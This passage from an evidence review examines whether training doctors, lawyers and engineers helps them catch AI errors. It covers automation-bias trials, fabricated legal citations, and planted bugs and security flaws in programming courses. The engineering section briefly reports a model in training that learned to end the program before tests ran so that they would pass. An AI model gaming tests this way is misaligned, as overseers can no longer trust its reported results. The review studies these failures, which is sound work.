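There are more figures for the Mayo workshop, but they are also self-reported. The share of respondents who agreed that they were confident they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% before the session to 79.5% afterwards. The surveys did not test whether residents could spot an error.

Even the rise in confidence is uncertain. The surveys were anonymous, so Stephenson and colleagues could not match each resident's answers before and after the workshop, and they ran no significance tests. The percentages correspond to 32 of 53 residents before and 35 of 44 after. If nine residents who lacked confidence had skipped the second survey and nothing else had changed, the figure would still have risen to 73%. The workshop probably made some residents more confident, but perhaps fewer than the headline numbers suggest.

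More confidence is good if skill rises with it, but otherwise people may check less. As an invented example, suppose a doctor receives 100 wrong recommendations, and that looking one up exposes the error 90% of the time, while only reading it does so 40% of the time. A doctor who looks up 60 of them catches 54 that way and another 16 by reading the rest, for a total of 70. Now suppose a course leaves the doctor's skill unchanged but makes them confident enough to look up only 30. They catch 27 of those and 28 of the rest, for a total of 55. To make up for the lost checks, they would have to catch about 61% of errors by reading, up from 40%. This problem could easily arise in a busy clinic, where looking things up is the first thing people stop doing.

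Doctors could manage this by looking things up only when they feel unsure, if they tend to feel unsure when they are wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 111 novice medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate and that their confidence did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Experienced doctors may judge their own accuracy better, but residents are still learning.

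The Mayo surveys provide some evidence against this worry. The share of respondents concerned about inaccurate AI predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%, while trust in AI-based clinical tools changed little (60.4% to 65.9%). Residents who worry more about errors may check more, even if they also feel better at checking, though a general worry about AI is closer to suspicion than to skill at finding errors.

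Other courses may increase trust. After a tailored course, the GPs and internists in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* scored higher on test cases when they used AI. They also rated AI as more accurate and were more willing to use it. That may be reasonable if the AI was good, but higher scores with good advice are weak evidence of how the same doctors would respond to bad advice.

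### What happened when trained doctors got bad advice

Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, released in 2025 and later published in NEJM AI). The doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered prompt-writing, what language models can do, and critical evaluation. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional resources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

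The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

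| | Unaltered advice | Planted errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted difference on the three with planted errors was about twice as large, roughly 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis.

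So trained doctors remain vulnerable when the AI is wrong. If they had recognised every planted error and worked out the right answer themselves, the two groups should have scored about the same. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, or the same 14.

It is also hard to tell how much of the loss was automation bias, because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored the AI would still miss the help that doctors in the other group received. That help may have a large effect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial of doctors in Pakistan trained to use AI, found that access to a language model raised scores by 27.5 points compared with conventional resources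 alone. If help had the same effect in both trials, losing it in half the cases would lower scores by about 14 points, which is the whole difference that Qazi and colleagues found.

That calculation is rough because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty. Some doctors probably dropped a correct idea because of the AI, as some of the dermatologists did when a simulated AI contradicted them. But a lower diagnostic score doesn't measure how often doctors caught the AI's errors. It could reflect both doctors whom the AI misled and doctors who distrusted it but had no better diagnosis.

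A later trial suggests that changes to the tool can help doctors who already have training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light relies on other AIs for part of the checking, so it could fail when they share ChatGPT's mistake. The higher scores also do not show that the doctors became better at finding errors themselves.

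### Is AI advice different from a colleague's?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial in *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* They point out that bad information from a colleague also misleads doctors, so a drop in performance after bad advice is not unique to AI. They also argue that the right response depends on how well the doctor and the AI each perform on the task.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* summarises an experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*, in which inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whether the label attributed it to an AI or to a radiologist. This suggests that doctors partly need a general skill in weighing advice, which medical schools could teach without mentioning AI. But doctors may find a colleague's advice easier to judge than an AI's, because they can learn over the years which colleagues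 to trust on which questions, and a colleague who is unsure often sounds unsure. A mistake in a widely used model can also reach patients in thousands of clinics at once.

In the trial that compared AI access with conventional resources, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so those doctors would have done better on average by deferring to it more. In the trial with planted errors, doctors would have done better by deferring less on half the cases. A course that only urges scrutiny would help in situations like the second trial but might hurt in situations like the first.

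But a doctor in a clinic does not know which situation they are in. The model's average performance is a reason to take its advice seriously, but it is little help in judging whether a particular answer is bad. Written cases also make the model look better than it is, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. The woman with the stent would have been an easy case if her notes had mentioned it. The reply is a good argument against blanket suspicion, but doctors still need to learn to judge individual answers and to recognise the tasks where their own judgement adds something.

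### The missing comparison

A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training, and then counted the AI errors they caught, would settle much of this. The nearest randomized experiment seems to be *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which 175 university students imagined being clinicians and classified tissue samples by colour with an AI's help. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. That is promising for such a simple intervention, but the experiment tested a warning instead of a course, the students were not clinicians, and judging which of two colours is more common takes no medical knowledge.

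Studies with medical students have not filled the gap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked through cases with a chatbot. They did not reliably tell whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful. Like the result from Pakistan, this suggests that some teaching is not enough, but it does not show how the students would have done with none.

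One obstacle is recruiting a comparison group. The researchers who trained the GPs and internists considered adding a group that used AI without the course, but expected few doctors to repeat long tests without getting any education in return. A waiting list might solve this. Half the doctors would take the course before the test and half after it, so everyone would have a reason to finish. Another obstacle is that the field has no agreed test for certifying that learners can use AI safely, as Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*. Any such test would need to measure how often learners wrongly flag good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice.

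## What are lawyers taught, and does it help?

Most of what law schools teach about checking AI concerns citations. Students learn to check that a case exists and that the AI has described it accurately. Some courses also have students mark an AI's answers. As in medicine, though, no published trial appears to have tested whether the teaching helps people catch more errors. The closest trial measured how often law students used AI and what grades they got.

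### Fabricated citations and the duty to check

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem of AI-invented citations famous in 2023, when Judge Castel ordered the lawyers Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Appeals courts now quote Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project.

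Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions about material that an AI made up. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

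The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as more cases come to light. The quarterly figures and the total at the end of 2025 add up to about 2,100, some 230 below the current total, presumably because Charlotin has since found older decisions.

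None of this shows how well lawyers check AI advice. The database records only errors that filers missed and a court then noticed, and nobody knows how many others the filers caught first. It also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Judges can establish in minutes that a case does not exist, but when a brief omits its best argument, they just see a weak brief.

Penalties range from a warning to thousands of dollars, and some courts now also order training. Charlotin lists a California case, *Hill v. Workday*, in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI tool built for legal work. The judge imposed a $1,001 fine and four hours of live classes. Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and required 12 hours of classes. Nobody seems to have tested whether these classes help.

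The profession's main guidance in the US is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Competence requires them to understand what a tool can and cannot do, and candour towards the court requires them to make sure their filings are true. They must also charge reasonable fees and protect clients' secrets, which they could disclose by typing them into a public chatbot.

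Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and good experience with a tool can justify checking less. An article in the National Law Review objects that the tools change too quickly for this, so last week's experience may be a poor guide to today's version. The chess experiment that Liu reanalysed gives the objection some support, because people kept following an AI after its quality had collapsed, apparently because its earlier advice had been good.

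Court rules can be narrower. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). A lawyer could meet this requirement and still give the client bad advice.

### Five questions about one case

A real Indian decision shows what a full check involves. Suppose a client agreed in 2016 to buy land, and the seller now refuses to hand it over. The client wants specific performance, a court order making the seller go through with the sale. Indian courts had wide discretion to refuse such orders until a 2018 amendment made them the normal remedy. An AI advises the client's lawyer that the amendment doesn't help because it covers only later contracts, citing *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects*, a 2022 decision of India's Supreme Court.

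Does the case exist? The lawyer types the name into a legal database and opens the judgment, so it does.

To check whether the case supports the claim, the lawyer reads it and finds that the court did limit the amendment to later contracts. This step is easy to skip, even for someone already in trouble. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which one side complained that the other's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

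To check whether the case is still good law, the lawyer runs it through a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated it. The citator shows that the Supreme Court recalled the judgment in late 2024, so whether the amendment applies to earlier contracts is open to argument again. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three chatbots on Indian contract law in early 2026. On this point, Meta AI missed the recall, treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10.

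To check whether the cited authority governs these facts, the lawyer asks for all the paperwork and finds that the parties replaced the 2016 contract with a new one in 2020. The amendment was in force by then, so the AI's answer would have been wrong for this client even if the 2022 judgment had stood.

The AI discussed only the amendment. A buyer who wants specific performance must also prove that they were ready and willing to pay throughout, and this client may have spent the money on something else. The AI's answer contains no hint of this problem, so the lawyer has to know to ask whether the client still had the money.

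The first question is easy to teach because it has a yes-or-no answer and the same procedure works in tax law, land law and criminal law. A beginner can answer it, and so can software such as the Free Law Project's, which checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its records. The second question requires careful reading, and the third usually requires a paid subscription to a citator.

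Lawyers cannot answer the last two from a database, because the answers depend on facts about the client that may not be in any document, and on knowing what a good answer would contain. For an argument that hurts the client, the only remedy Hicks lists is "a lawyer who knows the client and the case". A teacher can give students practice at this but cannot turn it into a procedure.

Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check, as Emily Kapur, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says in Stanford University's *Inside Stanford Law School's evolving AI curriculum*. If an AI writes that no court has ever enforced a certain kind of clause, the lawyer has no cited case to look up. They have to search thoroughly enough to be confident that they would have found such a case if it existed.

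These harder questions probably matter more as the tools improve. Hicks cites tests in which briefs written by even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they could have contested, left out strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cited cases were all real, so a lawyer who checked only that they existed would have missed these problems.

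### What students do in the courses

Mark Lemley's final exam in intellectual property law at Stanford comes closest to auditing advice. Students grade an AI's answers to a set of exam questions. Lemley wants them to identify what is wrong, whether the citations are right and what is missing from the argument. These tasks cover most of the five questions. The exam could also measure students' catch rates and false-alarm rates if Lemley listed the AI's mistakes beforehand, but no such results seem to have been published.

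KU Law describes a five-day course at the University of Kansas in which seven students each tested one AI tool. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude and Lexis+ AI, a legal research product. Students asked them legal questions and marked each response correct, incomplete or incorrect by comparing it with an expert's answer. Lexis+ AI did best. Most of the tools wrongly answered a question about fault elements in Kansas law, which suggests a model may be less reliable on local rules than on general ones. The students had an expert's answer to compare against, which a lawyer advising a client does not, so the exercise was closer to evaluating a system than to auditing advice.

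The fullest published plan is *Advanced Legal Research with AI Tools Syllabus* (Diaz, 2026), for a 14-week course at Nova Southeastern University in Florida. The first three weeks cover traditional research, and students present findings on several legal issues without using AI. The reasoning is that someone who cannot spot a mistake about which court's law applies cannot supervise an AI that makes one. A later week covers automation bias and other ways people misjudge fluent answers.

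In week nine students learn to verify the source, the proposition and the treatment, which correspond to the first three questions about the Indian case. The class also discusses why asking an AI to check its own work, or another AI's, is not verification. Two weeks later the class covers fit and omission. Students read the facts before consulting an AI, treat the issues it suggests as hypotheses, and learn to watch for answers that miss a decisive defence.

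Students lose a full letter grade for a single invented citation in one written assignment. The final exam, worth 35% of the marks, is a timed research task in which students can use any AI tools they like. They hand in a memo, an email to the client and a document ready for the court, along with a log of how they checked everything. The log should discourage students from skipping steps. But if a student's memo contains no errors, the examiner can't tell whether the student caught the AI's errors or the AI made none. The examiner could tell if the exam included planted errors.

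Compulsory teaching tends to be much shorter. In February 2025, Case Western Reserve University became the first law school to require AI training, according to ABA Journal's *Class Is in Session*. All its first-year students take a weekend course on how language models work, the ethical rules (including Opinion 512) and tools such as CoCounsel and Gemini. Mississippi College also has a compulsory first-year certificate. These courses reach students who would never choose an elective, though a weekend leaves little time to practise checking. It is hard to say how many schools teach AI. In an ABA survey, 55% of the schools that answered had classes devoted to it, but only 29 of the 200 deans approached replied, and schools that teach AI were probably more likely to answer.

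### What ten minutes of training changed

The best evidence on training law students comes from Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*. They randomly divided 164 law students into three groups for an issue-spotting exam, in which students read a set of facts and identify the legal problems. One group had no AI, another could choose to use a language model, and the third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

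Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027). Untrained students with access scored no better than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

That is a good result for ten minutes of training, but the trial measured adoption and exam quality, not whether trained students were better at noticing when the model was wrong. They could have earned higher grades by accepting more good suggestions while missing the same share of bad ones. This fits Chen and Bao's own estimates, which suggest that most of the gain came from getting more students to use the model rather than from helping existing users to use it better.

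The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the training raised grades only by getting more students to use the model. If so, the extra 15% of students who took up the model would each have had to gain about 1.8 grade points (0.27 divided by 0.15), or nearly two letter grades. That seems too much, so either the training also helped in some other way or chance inflated the result. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.51 grade points, so the true effect could be small.

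### Do students learn to check by getting caught out?

John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India, and 71.1% reported no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Most (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 52.6% said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. The survey used a convenience sample and self-reported answers, so the real figures could be quite different.

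Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that students may learn to check after being misled by a fake, and they propose laboratory sessions in which students look for hallucinations. But it is at least as likely that students who check more find more fakes, since a student who never looks up a citation will rarely discover that it is fake. The survey did not compare checking habits by training, so it offers no evidence on whether the trained students checked more.

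Their test of the chatbots does support one piece of advice, which is not to rely on a model's stated confidence. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI each answered 60 questions and rated their certainty from 1 to 10. They gave 40 wrong verdicts in total and rated their certainty at 9 or 10 for 32 of them, including all 19 of Meta AI's. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict. Even so, a lawyer who checked only the answers the AI marked as doubtful would have missed most of the errors.

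### What reaches the finished work

The choice of tool also affects how many errors a lawyer has to catch. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. One tool, Vincent AI, is source-grounded, meaning it searches legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early reasoning model. It worked through a problem in steps before answering but did not search legal sources in the same way.

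Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. According to an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced some into the work of students who used it. But o1-preview also deepened the students' analysis, which Vincent AI did not clearly do.

This is closer to what matters in practice than a test of the tools alone, because it counts errors that remained after whatever checking the students did. But it cannot separate the tool's accuracy from how carefully the students checked. Vincent AI may have produced fewer hallucinations, or its links to sources may have made them easier to spot. A low count of hallucinations also does not mean that an answer was complete or that it applied the right rule.

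Grounding does not remove the problem either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading grounded legal research tools. Newer versions and newer reasoning models are probably better, but Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include lawyers who used LexisNexis legal products and still cited nonexistent cases in their filings.

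### Does checking cost more than the AI saves?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand. The argument assumes that language models have no grasp of whether what they write is true, and that lawyers have strict duties of honesty towards clients and courts. Yuvaraj teaches at the University of Auckland, though some press reports, such as one from Xira, credit the paper to Cornell University, whose name appears on the website that hosts it.

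Yuvaraj himself calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In a reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that the paradox rests on no new evidence and that lawyers can use AI for some parts of a file and not others. But at least one student's experience fits the paradox. Vivian Hereens, who took a course on AI in legal practice at the University of Chicago, told UChicago Law that checking AI output had sometimes taken longer than ordinary research, though she became more optimistic during the course.

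The paradox has to be weighed against the measured gains from AI. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. With the later tools, Schwarcz and colleagues found statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. A trial at Minnesota that also tested students' later unaided reasoning found an overall improvement of nearly 60% from AI, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

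Suppose a memo takes three hours without AI. If quality stays the same, a 50% gain in productivity cuts that to two hours, and a 130% gain cuts it to about 78 minutes, so the lawyer saves between 60 and 102 minutes. If the memo cites 12 cases and the lawyer spends ten minutes on each, this further checking takes 120 minutes. That is more than the time saved in either case, so the paradox holds.

But a careful lawyer working without AI would have read those cases too, so only the extra checking should be subtracted from the time the tool saves. If half of the 120 minutes is extra, the lawyer saves no time at the low end and 42 minutes at the high end. The trial's times also include whatever checking the students chose to do, so part of the extra checking is already counted. For Vincent AI, whose users handed in no more hallucinations than students without AI, the results are fairly strong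 evidence against the claim that the gains are usually negligible. The evidence for o1-preview is weaker, because its users should have spent some of the time they saved on checking. The evidence for both tools is also limited because the students had no clients who could sue them.

Better models will not necessarily resolve the paradox. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a citation. If one in five is wrong, a lawyer finds an error for every 25 minutes of work. If one in 200 is wrong, each error takes nearly 17 hours to find, and a busy lawyer will be tempted to stop looking. Software can do most of the lookups, so checking citations need take a lawyer very little time. It helps much less with checking whether a case fits the client's facts or what the answer has left out, because a lawyer has to work out much of the answer alone to check those properly.

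## What are engineers taught, and does it help?

Engineers can automate more of their checking than doctors or lawyers can. A programmer can run an AI's code, and a chemical engineer can simulate an AI's pipe network before anyone builds it. Teachers can also plant an error in a program and confirm automatically that it breaks something, which has made very large exercises possible in programming courses. So far, these exercises have mostly tested how well students repair code they already know is broken, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong.

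### What a passing test leaves open

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer someone expected. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a function that finds the peak load on a steel brace from a list of sensor readings in kilonewtons (kN). The AI writes this in Python:

```
def peak_load(readings):
    highest = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r > highest:
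            highest = r
    return highest
```

The engineer tries the readings 3, 8 and 5 and gets 8, then tries a single reading of 4 and gets 4. Both tests pass, and the first runs every line of the function. But engineers commonly record tension as positive and compression as negative. If the brace is in compression and the readings are −3, −8 and −5, the function returns 0, which would mean the brace carries no load.

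A test with negative readings would expose this, but someone has to think of compression to write one. Even then, the obvious repair is to start from the first reading instead of 0, which makes the function return −3. That is the highest number in the list, so it will pass a test whose author also took "peak" to mean "highest". The engineer needed to know about the 8 kN of compression, which might buckle the brace. Running the code more often won't reveal this mistake, because the test contains it too. As with the sea-level oxygen cut-off in Nairobi, the rule is sound but doesn't fit the case.

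Real tests have gaps like this. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) cite *SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 analysis of a widely used set of real programming problems. It found that 31% of the AI-written fixes that had passed did so because the tests were weak. They also cite a model in training that was asked to make all the tests pass and learned to end the program before the tests could run.

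When code passes automated tests, people may also review it less well. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers working without AI usually have to understand a program before they can change it successfully, so making the change tests their understanding. When an AI writes the change and it passes the tests, the reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis argues from general psychology, not from experiments on AI code, but the worry is plausible, especially for beginners, who tend to be poor judges of what they don't know.

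### Planted bugs in a programming course

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025. The students had a week to try five tasks, such as finding the last zero in a list of numbers, and got credit for solving two. They described each task in a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replied with code. They could run the code against hidden tests, see which ones failed, and either edit the code or send another prompt.

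The model often solved these tasks correctly, which would have left many students with nothing to check. So the platform tested each answer before the student saw it. If the answer failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers called a natural bug. Natural bugs often arose because the prompt had left something out or described the task wrongly. If the answer passed, the platform had the same model write five versions with a realistic bug, and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. One planted bug counted every negative number twice. In about 7% of turns, no version qualified, and the student got correct code.

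The teachers warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The interface did not show which bugs were planted. After removing faulty logs, the researchers had 2,636 sessions (one student working on one task), about 90% of which ended in success. The table shows what students did about the bug in sessions that began with one.

| | Planted bug | Natural bug |
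|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Sent another prompt first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Next attempt succeeded | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Succeeded, among those who edited | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Succeeded, among those who sent a prompt | 87.7% | 43.3% |

Students seem to have responded sensibly. They tended to fix code that was nearly right. When the code solved the wrong problem, they tended to explain the task better, for instance by specifying the function's inputs and outputs. The gap in success held within each of the four tasks with enough data to compare, so it does not come only from harder tasks producing more natural bugs.

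But planted bugs were easier by design, since each one was a small change to a working program. The median student who edited a planted bug changed four characters, compared with 24 for a natural bug. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't attribute the difference in success to planting. The 87.7% success rate for new prompts is particularly weak evidence of skill. The platform counted a new prompt as successful if the model's answer was correct before another bug was planted in it. The model had just answered the previous prompt correctly, so a student could succeed by asking again. The 92.2% for editing is stronger evidence, although students who had already spotted the fault were probably more likely to choose editing.

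None of these figures is a catch rate, because students were finding and repairing bugs in code that failing tests had already shown to be wrong. The study also did not measure whether the practice made students better at detecting natural bugs later. It had no test before and after the exercise and no comparison group without planted bugs, and Pădurean and colleagues propose both as next steps. The session logs can't show whether students improved either. Success on natural bugs was lower across all turns (38.3%) than at the start of a session (51.2%), but this doesn't mean students got worse, because those who solved a task quickly had no later turns to count.

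The students thought the exercise was useful practice in reading and debugging code. About 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to locate and fix, and 64% said they understood their own code better than an AI's. Although both figures are self-reported, the second is a reason to worry about how well people review code they did not write.

Small planted slips may also differ from the errors that professionals will have to catch. *Tricky2* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models often introduce subtle errors in logic or in the use of data that differ from human bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that a person must still resolve some problems that depend on specialist knowledge or complex meaning. As models improve, simple slips will probably decline faster than misunderstandings of what the user wanted. If so, the Auckland students got extra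 practice on bugs that matter less, which they already handled well.

### When insecure code works perfectly

Ordinary tests help least with security, because insecure code often does everything its user asked for. Some teachers now plant security flaws instead of plain bugs. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (Frazier and Damevski, 2026) describes a method for inserting these flaws into students' own code, on the theory that examples in familiar code teach more than generic ones.

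*Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code* (2025) presents Bifröst, which adds an AI assistant to a code editor and sets it up to write insecure code. Students work with it and then get feedback on the flaws. It was used in classes with 61 students, who were vulnerable to the insecure code. The 21 who answered a survey afterwards reported more scepticism about AI output, but this could reflect suspicion more than skill at finding flaws.

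Professional programmers also accept insecure advice, sometimes after a warning. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, had 76 freelance developers write code to store users' passwords. A website should store only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that a thief who steals the database can't read the passwords. Three of the four groups used a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an old hashing method. MD5 is so fast that an attacker can try billions of guesses a second, but a login page that uses it still accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones.

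The researchers tried reminders about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on password storage. These made the developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about the suggestion still accepted a weak solution. They mistakenly thought it was secure and were often confident in their choice.

A warning had already pointed out the error to these developers, but they misjudged whether it mattered. The 32% alone doesn't show how much the warnings helped, which depends on how many developers would have accepted MD5 without one. But a course that taught developers to heed warnings would also need to teach them enough about hashing to understand the warnings.

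A plain instruction did better in a later experiment by some of the same researchers. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 freelancers to four groups. One group was free to work as they liked, one had to use an AI tool, one had to store the password securely, and one had to do both. The security instruction significantly improved the code, and the instruction to use AI did not weaken that effect. Developers given both instructions wrote more secure code than those who did not use AI.

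The two experiments are compatible, because the second let people use ordinary, unaltered AI tools. With a reasonably good tool, the bigger problem may be that nobody asked for security. In a smaller lab study that Yardim and colleagues ran in 2023, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got an answer that mentioned BCrypt, a deliberately slow hashing method made for passwords. The student used every suggestion except that one.

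Two other students in the lab asked ChatGPT for secure storage, and it recommended BCrypt to both. One preferred not to add an external library and the other had trouble importing it, so each asked for an alternative and received a faster, weaker method. This is underreliance, and to avoid it the students needed to know why BCrypt was worth the extra effort.

### Tests that the programmer cannot see

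A programmer repairing a known security flaw can make a different mistake, which Biolo and colleagues call a fake fix. The patched program passes every test the programmer can see, but the flaw remains. For instance, the patch might block the exact attack in the test but not a slight variation. To detect fake fixes, the researchers wrote hidden tests that try other attacks on the same flaw and run only once, when the programmer submits the patch.

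The planned experiment would test whether AI help leads people to submit more fake fixes. Sixty freelance developers would each repair four programs, two with an AI and two without, and have up to 30 minutes per program. So far, the plan and a pilot have been published. The pilot had eight PhD students, who used GPT-4o-mini and had 20 minutes per program.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
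| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Average time | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 8 | 9 |
| Also passed all the security tests | 8 | 7 |
| Fake fixes | 0 | 2 |

Biolo and colleagues had predicted more fake fixes with AI, but the only two in the pilot were made without it. This result means little in such a small pilot. If fake fixes were equally likely with and without AI, both would occur without it about a quarter of the time. The students' comments are less reassuring than the scores. The students said they understood little about the databases involved and trusted the AI's output with little checking.

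The prediction rested partly on a 2023 study in which Perry and colleagues reported that people using an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their code as more secure. Far stronger models have replaced that one, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Hidden tests could be useful for judging courses. An instructor could give trained and untrained engineers the same AI-written patches, some of them fake fixes, and count how many of the fakes each group approved. The hidden tests would show which patches were fake, provided that whoever wrote the tests had thought of the right attacks.

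### Teaching review and testing

Programming teachers taught testing and code review long before ChatGPT, and some now want to emphasise them more. *From Specifications to Implementation in the Gen-AI Era* (Wang, Beigi Rizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at the University of British Columbia in which 69 students, mostly in groups of four, built a phone app and its server. In one stage they wrote tests, some of which simulated failures of outside services, and reviewed their code by hand and with automated tools. They could use any AI tools, but had to report which ones they used at each stage and analyse those tools' strengths and weaknesses.

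Wang and colleagues found no correlation between how much the groups said they relied on AI and the grades they got. With only 18 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and grades don't measure how many AI errors a group caught. In summer 2025, two of the course's teaching assistants built a similar project with AI tools and found that the tools needed small, specific tasks and close supervision by a skilled developer. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the advice about small tasks may be out of date. The case for teaching students to review the tools' work is stronger, because someone still has to decide whether a program does what its users need.

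*Enabling Secure Coding* (Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Siemens, the German engineering company. After two days of teaching, 18 industry developers were given code with security flaws. They had to mark the flaws they could find before the platform would let them consult GPT-4o-mini. They could then revise their comments and repair the code.

As in the Mainz exercise, people commit to a view before they see the AI's. This also provides a record of their views before and after the AI's advice, which Schemmer and colleagues' reliance ratios require. But the early results come largely from a survey. Twelve of the 18 were at least somewhat confident that they could spot vulnerabilities, which is weak evidence of how many they actually spotted.

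Other courses try to change students' attitudes. Overklift and Zaidman (2026), in *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, used three interventions over ten weeks at Delft University of Technology to persuade first-year students that understanding code still matters. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust* (2025) describes a study in which students' trust in AI programming tools rose in the short term, but this does not necessarily mean they became better at judging individual answers.

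### How mechanics students say they check

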